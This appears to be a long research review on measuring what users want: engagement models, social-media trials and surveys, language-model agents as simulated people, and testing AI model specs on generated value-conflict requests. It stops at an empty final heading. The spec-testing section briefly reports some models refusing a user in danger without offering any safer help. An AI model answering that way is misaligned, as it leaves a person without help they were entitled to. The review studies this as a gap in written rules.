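Companies mostly infer what users want from what users do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how this can go wrong even for a company that only wants to make its users happy. A guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party may love them, or he may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl, and if she refills it for a guest who wanted it gone, she makes things worse.

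In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of one user, who sees a stream of items:

1. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness. If it appeals, the user goes straight on to the next item.
2. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay or leave.
3. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
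4. An item that the reflective self wants is worth *v* on average. Every item, wanted or not, costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

On average, the user sees 1/(1 − *q*) wanted items, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted ones before the reflective self gets a chance to leave. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

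Suppose, to use invented numbers, that *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, and that users currently want five items and leave as soon as they have seen them. The company then tries two changes to its content:

| | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current content (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer (*q* = 0.89, *p* = 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
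| More moreish content (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from five items to nine, but one nearly doubles the benefit to users and the other removes most of it. As with the two versions of the chocolate and kale model, the company can't tell from session length which change helped.

If the company makes its content slightly more moreish, with *p* = 0.83, the session grows to about ten items and the net benefit falls to about zero. Beyond that point, the reflective self decides not to visit at all, so the company would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

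Engagement can also mislead when nobody acts on impulse. A viewer who watches five short repair videos, each with a net benefit of 2, gains 10. If the creator stretches the same advice over fifteen videos with a net benefit of 0.5 each, the viewer watches three times as many and gains only 7.5. However, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users close to the greatest possible benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

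Other records of behaviour can help a company work out what kind of content it has. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. The company can also suggest a break, which gives the user's reflective self a chance to take over. If many users leave at that point, they had probably stayed on impulse. These inferences rest on assumptions about how a break affects people, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge designers can't get from the data alone.

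### Asking people about each tweet

A more direct method is to ask users what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this with 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have put at the top of each person's feed, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

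Readers rated the engagement-based tweets higher, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and researchers often regard a difference of 0.2 as small.) Among political tweets, they rated the engagement-based ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement-based tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier.

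Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement-based ranking. But that ranking gave people only slightly more of what they said they wanted, and less of it in politics. This is good evidence against treating engagement as a measure of stated preferences for political content. It is weaker evidence against engagement in general, because the ranking was compared with the most recent tweets from accounts participants had already chosen, which are hard to improve on. Even a slight improvement suggests that engagement contains some information about what people value.

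The survey answers also had problems. Milli and colleagues built a feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. People may really want such a feed, but it could still harm their understanding of their neighbours.

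There were only twenty tweets to choose from, and half had been selected for engagement, so few may have been civil posts from opponents. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and some may have tired of answering the same questions about twenty tweets.

### Paying people to leave

We can learn little about how someone's life is going from whether she wants to see a tweet. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran two randomised trials before the 2020 US presidential election. The trials included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to deactivate for the first week only. At the end, participants reported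 how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of these three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result no longer met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they corrected for testing many outcomes. Both effects are small. Quitting Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In a large review of trials, psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy improved well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook effect.

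The effect on some people could be larger than the average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations. But Allcott and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation.

People who gave up a service they had used every day felt slightly better on average, which counts against the premise that more use always means more welfare. The trials can't show what would happen if people gave up social media altogether, because most participants switched to other apps. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only nine fewer minutes a day on their phones. Those who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before. The trials therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other phone activities.

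The results also call for caution because fewer than 1% of the people invited by Meta, which owns both services, completed the study. Those who stayed away longer also earned $125 more, which may have improved some people's mood. But the trials were about twenty times larger than any earlier experiment of this kind, and Meta could check who had stayed away.

Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effects without using randomisation. They compared the moods of people who used the services more or less, and followed the same people over time, with the usual statistical adjustments. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and sometimes suggested harm where the trials had found benefit, or the reverse. A company therefore can't rely on matching usage records to a mood survey to find out how its service affects people. A simulator fitted to the matched data could reproduce it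 well and still be wrong about whether an extra hour's use helps or harms people.

### Users who would prefer that nobody used the service

People often demand a lot of money to give up services that seem to make them slightly unhappier. One possible explanation is that they use the services compulsively. Another is that leaving is unpleasant mainly because everyone else stays.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation on American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks under different conditions. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer would generate an offer and that a selected student would receive it only if her answers showed she would accept it.

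| Average payment a user would need | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave while other students stay | $55 | $47 |
| To leave after the researchers have asked other participating students to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| To have all participating students leave, including herself | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would pay to have the platform switched off for everyone. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for this.

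The first payment compares using TikTok with being left out of it, and the last compares using TikTok with a campus that doesn't have it. Subtracting the first from the last gives the dollar value of being left out, which is −24 − 55 = −$79 for the average TikTok user and −6 − 47 = −$53 for the average Instagram user. These students use TikTok because being left out would be worse, though they would be better off without it on campus. As on Pancs and Vriend's ring of households, people who each make the best choice available can produce a result that many of them dislike.

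This explanation doesn't require anyone to act on impulse. A break reminder might help a user who scrolls on impulse, but not one who has calmly decided that she can't miss what her friends are posting. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports why people stay on platforms that they wish were gone. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users.

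When Bursztyn and colleagues asked other students the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps, the average user would have needed a substantial payment to accept everyone giving them up, so the students weren't simply hostile to technology. Opinions about Instagram were divided: the median user would have needed $10 to accept a campus without it, even though the average user would have paid to get rid of it.

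The main weakness of the experiment is that no campus switched off either platform. The researchers had said this would happen only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never did. The answers are therefore predictions about a situation few students had experienced. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more.

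The answers also depended on the question. Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid for a month without TikTok on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%, so TikTok looks worse than Instagram on the first question but better on the second. Both sets of answers could be sincere, since the two situations differ. But a company that asked only one question could draw the wrong conclusion about which service its users resent more.

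### Changing the ranking for six months

Most designers want to know whether to rank content differently, and they can't learn that from a trial in which people quit. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. One version moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, another also moved down insults and outrage, and a third added news from credible sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or were likely to interest both sides. A control group kept the ordinary rankings.

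Averaged over the five versions, the new rankings slightly reduced people's dislike of the opposing party, by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports no effects in the short surveys that the extension placed in people's feeds either.

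On X, people spent more time with feeds designed to be less divisive, which contradicts the common fear that such feeds must drive users away. But the surveys gave no evidence that the extra time reflected greater well-being, so engagement could not have substituted for the other measures here.

Finding no effect on well-being is only weak evidence that ranking doesn't affect it. The researchers designed four of the five rankings to reduce political hostility and the fifth to inform people about the news. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. The last survey had 3,739 responses, compared with more than 31,000 in Allcott and colleagues' trials, so Stray and colleagues may have missed an effect as small as the one from quitting Facebook.

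### Using a few answers to check many clicks

Surveys can detect things that clicks can't, but a company gets too few survey answers to rank content by them alone. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than records of behaviour. Suppose a service offers 100,000 videos and receives 1,000 survey answers a day. That is one answer for every hundred videos, too few to rank individual videos. But if the service sorts its videos into ten categories, it gets about a hundred answers on each, enough to notice if people regularly regret watching videos in one of them.

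Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys mainly to find out where engagement is a reliable measure of welfare. If changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction, the company can keep using its plentiful engagement data. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the company might help people stop sooner.

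A company could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare this with how long they did stay. In the two-selves model, the difference equals the number of unwanted items, *p*/(1 − *p*). Minimizing this regret would be a poor objective by itself, because a company could eliminate it by driving everyone away. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case users could be best off with a little regret.

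Other methods build the answers into the ranking. Milli and colleagues describe one that counts passive behaviour, such as lingering on a post, only as far as it agrees with and predicts what people say they want. Another uses return visits to judge whether people, on reflection, find a service worth their time. These methods apply a small amount of direct evidence to a very large number of posts, but they have to assume that people who behave alike feel alike. If one viewer lingers out of interest and another out of disgust, the company needs more answers from both to tell the difference. Milli and colleagues report that, in practice, companies rarely observe stated preferences and engagement remains the main target for ranking.

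### What the researchers had to assume

Allcott and colleagues measured how leaving Facebook affects people's mood, and Bursztyn and colleagues found that many of the students they studied minded being left out. The designers of a simulator would have had to make assumptions about both.

But the researchers still had to choose what to count as welfare. Allcott and colleagues measured it by whether people felt happy, depressed or anxious. By that measure, someone who follows a war on Facebook because her family lives nearby is worse off if the news frightens her, even if she would never choose to know less. Milli and colleagues measured it by what people said they wanted to see, which would put her news at the top of the feed.

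Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what people want on reflection is the best guide to their welfare. That is plausible for someone who scrolls until three in the morning and regrets it, but less so for someone who tells a survey that she wants fewer celebrity stories only because she is embarrassed to enjoy them.

Payments avoid some of these problems, because each student decides for herself what matters and how much. But averaging the payments gives more weight to students who would pay more. A student who would pay $100 to be rid of TikTok counts five times as much as one who would pay $20, even if the second dislikes it just as much and has less money.

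## Language models as simulated people

Allcott and colleagues could not have learned from an ordinary simulator how people feel after leaving Facebook, because its designers would have had to write in the answer themselves. Language models may change this, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, including people's accounts of quitting social media, moving house and waiting to see a doctor. Simulated people built on such a model may do things their designers did not expect, for reasons the designers did not supply.

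Using language models as simulated people is the strongest challenge to the claim that simulation alone cannot correct a false premise. A false premise goes uncorrected if nothing else in the program conflicts with it, and designers who write every rule themselves may never create a conflict. A language model adds a vast number of premises learned from data, some of which may contradict the designers' own.

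### How to build a simulated person

*Generative Agents* (2023), an early and influential example, placed 25 agents in a small town called Smallville for two simulated days.

The agents talked to one another, and news of a Valentine's Day party and of one agent's run for mayor spread through the town. Researchers have since tried to make such agents resemble real people.

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into five parts: the language model, instructions about the situation, a persona that describes who the agent is, a memory of what has happened so far, and a routine for reasoning before each action. Most of this reaches the model as a prompt, the text it responds to.

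Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *USERARENA*, simulate shoppers on a large Asian shopping site. Each decision takes four steps:

1. The program writes a prompt with the shopper's profile, up to 20 recent purchases and 20 recent clicks, the session so far, the current page and the possible actions.
2. The language model writes a short reason in the first person and picks one action, such as scrolling, opening an item or buying it.
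3. The simulated site carries out the action and shows the next page.
4. The program adds the action and the reason to the history, and the cycle repeats until the shopper leaves.

Interviews can provide a much richer persona than a shopping history. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a model the person's interview transcript or survey answers and told it to imitate that participant. They left the answers it had to predict out of the prompt.

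Sometimes the model finds an answer in a passing remark, and sometimes it has to infer one. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The challenge to the limit on simulation depends on these inferences, because they combine what the researchers supplied with what the model learned elsewhere.

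### A patient with a second complaint

The clinic's program assumed that patients leave on time. Suppose that many patients in the clinic's town stay longer because they save up several problems for one visit, and the designers don't know this. The designers replace their fixed patients with language-model agents, give each a short profile, and let each talk to a simulated doctor until it is ready to leave. One profile describes a 71-year-old widow who lives an hour away by bus and has an appointment about her knee. After four minutes the doctor hands her a prescription. She thanks him and asks whether he could also look into her dizzy spells while she is there.

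Her profile mentions neither dizziness nor a habit of saving up complaints. The model has learned from human writing that people who find it hard to reach a doctor often raise several problems at once. If 40% of the agents do this and each takes five extra minutes, the average visit lasts seven minutes and the doctor sees 68 patients a day instead of 96. This result contradicts a premise about how patients behave, and it comes from information that none of the designers supplied.

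This works only if the designers let the agents decide when to leave. If the program had ended every conversation after five minutes, the widow's behavior could not have revealed the designers' mistake. What the model learned must also be true of this town. A designer who trusts the original premise could reply that the widow is a stock character from medical dramas. Timing a morning of real appointments would settle the question, and the simulation gives the manager a reason to do it.

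The correction doesn't change the value premise that every visit counts as one unit of benefit, so the program now ranks five-minute visits higher, by 68 to 24.

A simulation can therefore reveal its designers' mistakes if it contains somebody else's evidence. The manager who bought her program from a firm that had timed thousands of appointments also relied on somebody else's evidence, but the firm could tell her what it had measured. Nobody can easily say which texts a language model's picture of the widow came from, or whether those texts were accurate. Researchers have to compare the agents with real people to judge premises learned this way.

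### How well the agents match people's answers

In the best-known result, the first version of Park and colleagues' work reported that agents built from interviews were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the agents were 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers two weeks later. Because people don't always repeat their answers, the agents got fewer than 85% of the answers right.

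In November 2026 Park and colleagues published a revised version with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the unadjusted figures:

| Information given to the agent | Survey answers matched | Average error in money games | Median exaggeration of experimental effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics, such as age and race | 60.4% | 0.27 | 8.2 times |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.27 | 5.8 times |
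| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 | 5.5 times |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 | 5.2 times |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 | 4.9 times |
| *For comparison: the same person two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.21 | |
| *For comparison: the most common answer or average choice* | 59.3% | 0.28 | |

Always guessing the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% as accurate as people are at reproducing their own earlier answers. An agent that knows only someone's demographics does hardly any better. Agents given interviews close half the gap between guessing the most common answer and people's own consistency, and agents given both interviews and surveys close two-thirds of it. This is good evidence that agents given interviews capture something about particular individuals.

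The results were different in the games, including one where a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. No agent predicted people's choices better than a guess of the average choice, however much it knew about them. The agents also behaved more like players who only want to maximise their earnings than real people did. A designer who falsely assumes that people care only about money could run these agents and take the results as confirmation.

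The agents were also too alike. The survey answers of agents given only demographics varied 70% as much as those of real people, and the answers of agents given interviews and surveys varied 87% as much. The agents' opinions also matched their politics more closely than real people's do. A simulation might therefore leave out the rare people a designer is worried about, such as a viewer who skips meals after watching certain videos.

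*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, against 76.8% for a statistical model that used demographics. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of the system's predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with about 5.1% for the statistical model and about 5.6% when the national figure was used for every group. The language model added information in this study, but most of the accuracy was available without it.

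### From answers to the effects of a change

Designers usually want to know what will happen if they change something. Agents can match people's present answers quite well and still mispredict the effects of a change.

In October 2026 Zhao and colleagues tested simulated shoppers against a real experiment. A shopping site had shown two groups of customers different product rankings and measured the difference in how often they clicked. The researchers ran the same two rankings on 10,000 simulated users. For most of the simulators, they also measured how often the simulator predicted a real shopper's next action, leaving out scrolling and giving each type of action equal weight.

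| Simulator | Next actions predicted correctly | Simulated effect divided by real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, with no special training | | 0.004 |
| AlignUSER | 25.0% | 0.020 |
| Shop-R1 | 19.0% | 0.162 |
| Customer-R1 | 31.1% | 0.191 |
| STA | 29.0% | 0.297 |
| OPTD, the researchers' own method | 32.0% | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol | | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | | 2.154 |

All eight models predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but their estimates of its size ranged from almost zero to more than twice the real effect. Suppose the new ranking raises clicks by 0.5 percentage points but is worth adopting only if it raises them by at least 0.7. GPT-6-Sol would predict a gain of 0.79 points and GPT-6-Luna a gain of 1.08, so both predictions would wrongly favor adopting it.

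Customer-R1 and OPTD predicted single actions almost equally well, but Customer-R1 reproduced 19% of the effect and OPTD reproduced 71%. A company that checked only single actions would have had little reason to prefer OPTD. The comparison covers only one pair of rankings, so it doesn't show which simulator would come closest on another pair.

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested whether agents can reproduce 30 classic experiments on groups of people, on topics such as cooperation, markets and the spread of information. They first described each experiment to a language model and asked which way the effect would go, then ran the experiment with agents built on the same model. They scored each model by the share of effects in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

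All eight models did worse at simulating results than at predicting them. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when it predicted the results and 0.453 when its agents produced them. In the simulations, 66% of effects were in the right direction, 21% were in the wrong direction, and the rest were absent. Giving GLM-5.3's agents the model's own prediction raised the score only to 0.520, an increase that could be due to chance.

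Zheng and colleagues explain how a model can understand people and still fail to act like them. Suppose people cooperate if and only if they think it pays, and a rule change raises the share who think so from a quarter to three-quarters. Cooperation among real people then rises by 50 percentage points. The simulated agents hold the same beliefs, but their training has made them so agreeable that they always cooperate, and the rule change has no effect in the simulation.

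Interaction can cause errors in a simulation even if each agent's choices look right on their own. Suppose two players each pick heads or tails at random and then pick again, hoping to match. The first player always repeats her choice, and the second sees that choice before picking again. A real person in the second role copies it and matches every time, but a simulated agent that picks the opposite never matches. In both cases each player picks heads half the time, so a researcher who checks the players separately will find no difference between people and agents.

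Agents did worse in experiments with more steps between the change and its result, which fits this account. Their average score across the models was 0.011 in experiments about networks and communication, against 0.508 in social psychology. A designer who is unsure of a behavioural premise may therefore do better to ask a language model directly whether the premise is true than to simulate a crowd. However, the high scores for prediction may be inflated, because these are classic experiments and the models may have learned their published results.

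### One persona in two formats

Small changes to a prompt can also alter what the agents do. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets none. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise points.

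Agents built on GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when their persona was a paragraph of plain prose, but 23.0% of the time when it was a list of bullet points with the same meaning. A researcher might therefore conclude that strategic people learn to cooperate, or the opposite, depending on which format they happened to use.

The largest shift between formats differed for other models, at 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for a DeepSeek model. Moving from prose to bullet points changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when two agents played each other, but by only 27 on average against opponents that followed fixed strategies. The effect may be larger between two agents because each reacts to the other, so one defection can lead to many more.

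These models are older, but Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in GLM-5.3. When they reworded the general instruction telling agents to play their roles, intending to keep its meaning, the score rose from 0.220 to 0.593.

This sensitivity makes it easy for designers to put a false premise back in. Suppose the clinic's programmer sees simulated patients overrunning their appointments, thinks this is a fault, and adds "You respect the doctor's time" to the prompt. The widow now keeps her dizzy spells to herself, the doctor sees 96 patients again, and the simulation appears to confirm the original premise. Sarangi and colleagues warn that researchers can tune prompts this way without realising it, until the simulation is certain to give the result they wanted.

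### The right result for the wrong reason

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, find that many early projects judged simulated people by rating how believable they seemed. The widow's question about her dizzy spells is believable whether 40% of patients behave like her or only 4%, so the manager couldn't learn from such a rating how long visits last. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, add that a model may fill the gaps in a persona with stereotypes, which can make an agent more convincing but less accurate.

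Matching real data is a better test, but a simulation can pass it for the wrong reason. Zhao, Pham and Vincent borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way, so the sticks can't show which multiplication problems children find hard. Similarly, a simulation that reproduces past behaviour through an unrelated process is a poor guide to the effects of an untried policy.

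*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulated Chicago, replacing Schelling's rule with a language model that decided whether each of 19,235 households would move. The simulation started from the 2010 census and moved 15% of households at random, which lowered the index of dissimilarity between black and white residents from 0.835 to 0.716. After 15 rounds of moves, the index had climbed back to 0.782. One version of Schelling's simple rule reached 0.788 on the same map, so this figure alone can't show which kind of decision is closer to the real one. The language model did better with several groups at once. Two more elaborate rules came closer to the original black-white index but separated Asian and white residents too much, while the language model got the Asian-white index almost exactly right.

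Zhang and colleagues used published studies to write an ideal share of own-group neighbours into each household's profile, yet they write that the households' different racial preferences arise "without any hand-coded preference rule". When they removed race from the prompts in part of the city, segregation fell instead of rising. The result therefore depends on information about race, but this test doesn't show whether the model would produce the preferences without being given them. The researchers could test that by describing each area's racial mix and leaving out the ideal shares.

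Including the published studies was reasonable because they are evidence about real people. But since they were included, the households' preferences agreeing with them isn't additional evidence. Segregation also stopped rising near its real level partly because of limits on how many households could move. Without those limits, it rose too far.

Li and Tao describe another way that a simulation's premise can come back as its result. Many policies work by changing what people see, what they can do or what it costs them. If a simulated social network has no ranking system, its designers can only represent a new ranking with an instruction such as "you now see less false news". The agents then act out what the model associates with that sentence, so the run doesn't test the ranking.

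### A simulated report of satisfaction

UserArena's simulated shoppers predict clicks, so even a perfect match with the real experiment would not show whether people were happy with what they bought. Designers can ask the agents about satisfaction directly. Each household in the Chicago simulation gives a satisfaction score when it decides whether to move, and designers could ask the widow whether she felt rushed.

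A simulated patient's answer is a prediction of what a real patient would say. It is evidence about welfare only if real patients would answer in much the same way and their answers would reflect how well they are doing. Researchers who survey real patients need only the second condition to hold. Tencent's DASH shows how easily the first condition can fail, because its prompt tells the model which satisfaction scores normally go with a click.

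Researchers can test the first condition by comparing simulated and real answers, as Park and colleagues did for attitudes. But even if agents matched how satisfied people are now, they might not predict how a change would affect them. In Allcott and colleagues' trial, leaving Facebook improved people's mood by 0.060 standard deviations. If agents exaggerated this effect by a factor of 4.9, the median for Park and colleagues' best agents, it would appear to be 0.29 standard deviations, and quitting Facebook would seem to help people slightly more than the average psychological treatment does.

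The model may also repeat a common opinion that is wrong. People write a great deal about whether social media makes them miserable, but few have compared six weeks with it to six weeks without it. A simulated user who says she would be much happier offline may accurately imitate what people believe, even if they are wrong.

Some harms don't appear in anyone's reports. A patient whose doctor missed a serious illness may leave a five-minute visit satisfied, and a simulated patient may also report being satisfied. Simulations also can't settle how to weigh one patient's benefit against another's, though they may predict how people would answer.

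Simulated complaints can still help designers notice a bad value premise. If dozens of agents say they felt rushed, the manager has a reason to ask real patients whether short visits help them.

### When to rely on simulated people

The case for using these agents is strongest when the alternative is no test at all. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) gives the example of a crowd at a large event. A simulation could reveal a weak point in the evacuation plan before anyone is in danger, and the organisers could then inspect the actual exit. A false alarm would do little harm. Researchers are already trying agents on broader questions. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses them to simulate how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy, and lists earlier work on universal basic income and vaccine hesitancy.

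Simulated people can also help designers choose what to test on real ones. A company with 50 possible rankings and enough customers to test only three could simulate all 50 first. Park and colleagues' results offer some support for this, because their best agents exaggerated effects but mostly put them in the right order, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real sizes. That correlation comes from only five experiments. If a fifth of the simulated effects are in the wrong direction, as with GLM-5.3, the company will also discard some good rankings without learning which ones they were.

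Designers should not use the simulated effects to decide how many real people to test. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if a simulation overstates an effect by a factor of 4.9, a trial planned from it will have about a twenty-fourth of the people it needs.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues ask researchers to check whether a result survives reasonable changes to the simulation. Some changes alter only the presentation, such as replacing prose with bullet points. Others alter the set-up, such as the language model or the network that connects the agents. A simulation used only to suggest an idea needs a few checks, one used to explain why something happens needs more, and one used to recommend a policy needs the most.

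To the objection that every scientific method is sensitive to such choices, Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have developed routines for handling that sensitivity. To the objection that audits cost too much, they reply that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim and disclose which ones they left unchecked. Both replies seem right. But an audit is a form of sensitivity analysis, so it can show that a result is fragile but not that a stable result is true. For example, none of the five kinds of agent that Park and colleagues built could beat a simple average in the money games. A researcher who varied the personas in this way would have found a stable result and might have trusted it.

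Luo and colleagues want further conditions met before a simulation of a whole population can influence policy. The people it represents should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about their behaviour. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation, and the people affected should have a formal way to contest it. These conditions address misuse as well as error, since a government could use a simulation of how immigrants respond to policy to design better services or to find the most effective way to drive them out.

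Luo and colleagues also object to validating simulations of marginalised groups only against historical data, because discrimination helped to produce those data. For example, a simulation of Chicago can closely match the 2010 census but attribute to free choice a residential pattern that covenants and violence helped to create. Luo and colleagues want developers to compare the results with what communities report about their own lives, and to treat any disagreement as a failure of the model.

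That rule is sensible for questions about how people live now and what they fear. A black family avoiding a white district, for example, is a better source on both than any census. The rule is less convincing for predictions about a policy nobody has experienced, because people can also be wrong about what they will do. If the family says it would move to the district once it was safe, but the simulation predicts it would stay where it is, a small real trial would be better evidence than either.

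## Testing written principles for AI models on generated scenarios

Companies that develop language models write down how the models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution. Both companies use these documents in training, so each document serves as an objective. Most of the principles look sensible on their own, but nobody can work out in their head what hundreds of them together require in every conversation. A program can generate thousands of conversations and check them for problems.

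### Requests that force a choice

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then built and scored their scenarios in five steps:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values from the list.
2. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that made it hard to honour both values. For example, an internet company asks whether to charge poorer areas less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness.
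3. The language model wrote two more versions, in which the user already leaned towards one of the values.
4. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests.
5. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value, from 0 for answers that strongly oppose it to 6 for answers that strongly favour it, and placed every answer on the scale.

This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, of which about 300,000 were clearly different from one another. Disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the models' scores, for whichever value divides them more:

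*D* = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

If five models score 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 on the more divisive value, *D* is about 0.5. If they score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 1, it is about 2.3. Zhang and colleagues treat a *D* of 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to score three or more points apart. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

### What disagreement predicts

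Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three language models each read the whole spec, the request and the answer, and decided by majority whether the answer complied. Unclear cases counted as failures.

| | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
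| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The middle row is unsurprising, since the more the answers differ, the more likely it is that at least one breaks a rule. The last row is better evidence of a flaw in the document. When answers vary more, at least one should be more likely to comply, so if all five fail, there may be no compliant answer. Zhang and colleagues found that all five models failed on 0.7% of requests with low disagreement and 9.7% of those with high disagreement.

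Some of these failures involved conflicting principles. Under the Model Spec, models were supposed to assume the best about a user's intentions but also avoid enabling harm, and the document did not specify how to handle risky information with legitimate research uses.

Other requests exposed gaps in the document. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways to protect themselves, while others only refused. The judges passed every answer, so the document gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

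Even in the high-disagreement group, at least one model complied with about 90% of requests. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to where a developer should look, but someone still has to read the clauses.

### A missing colon

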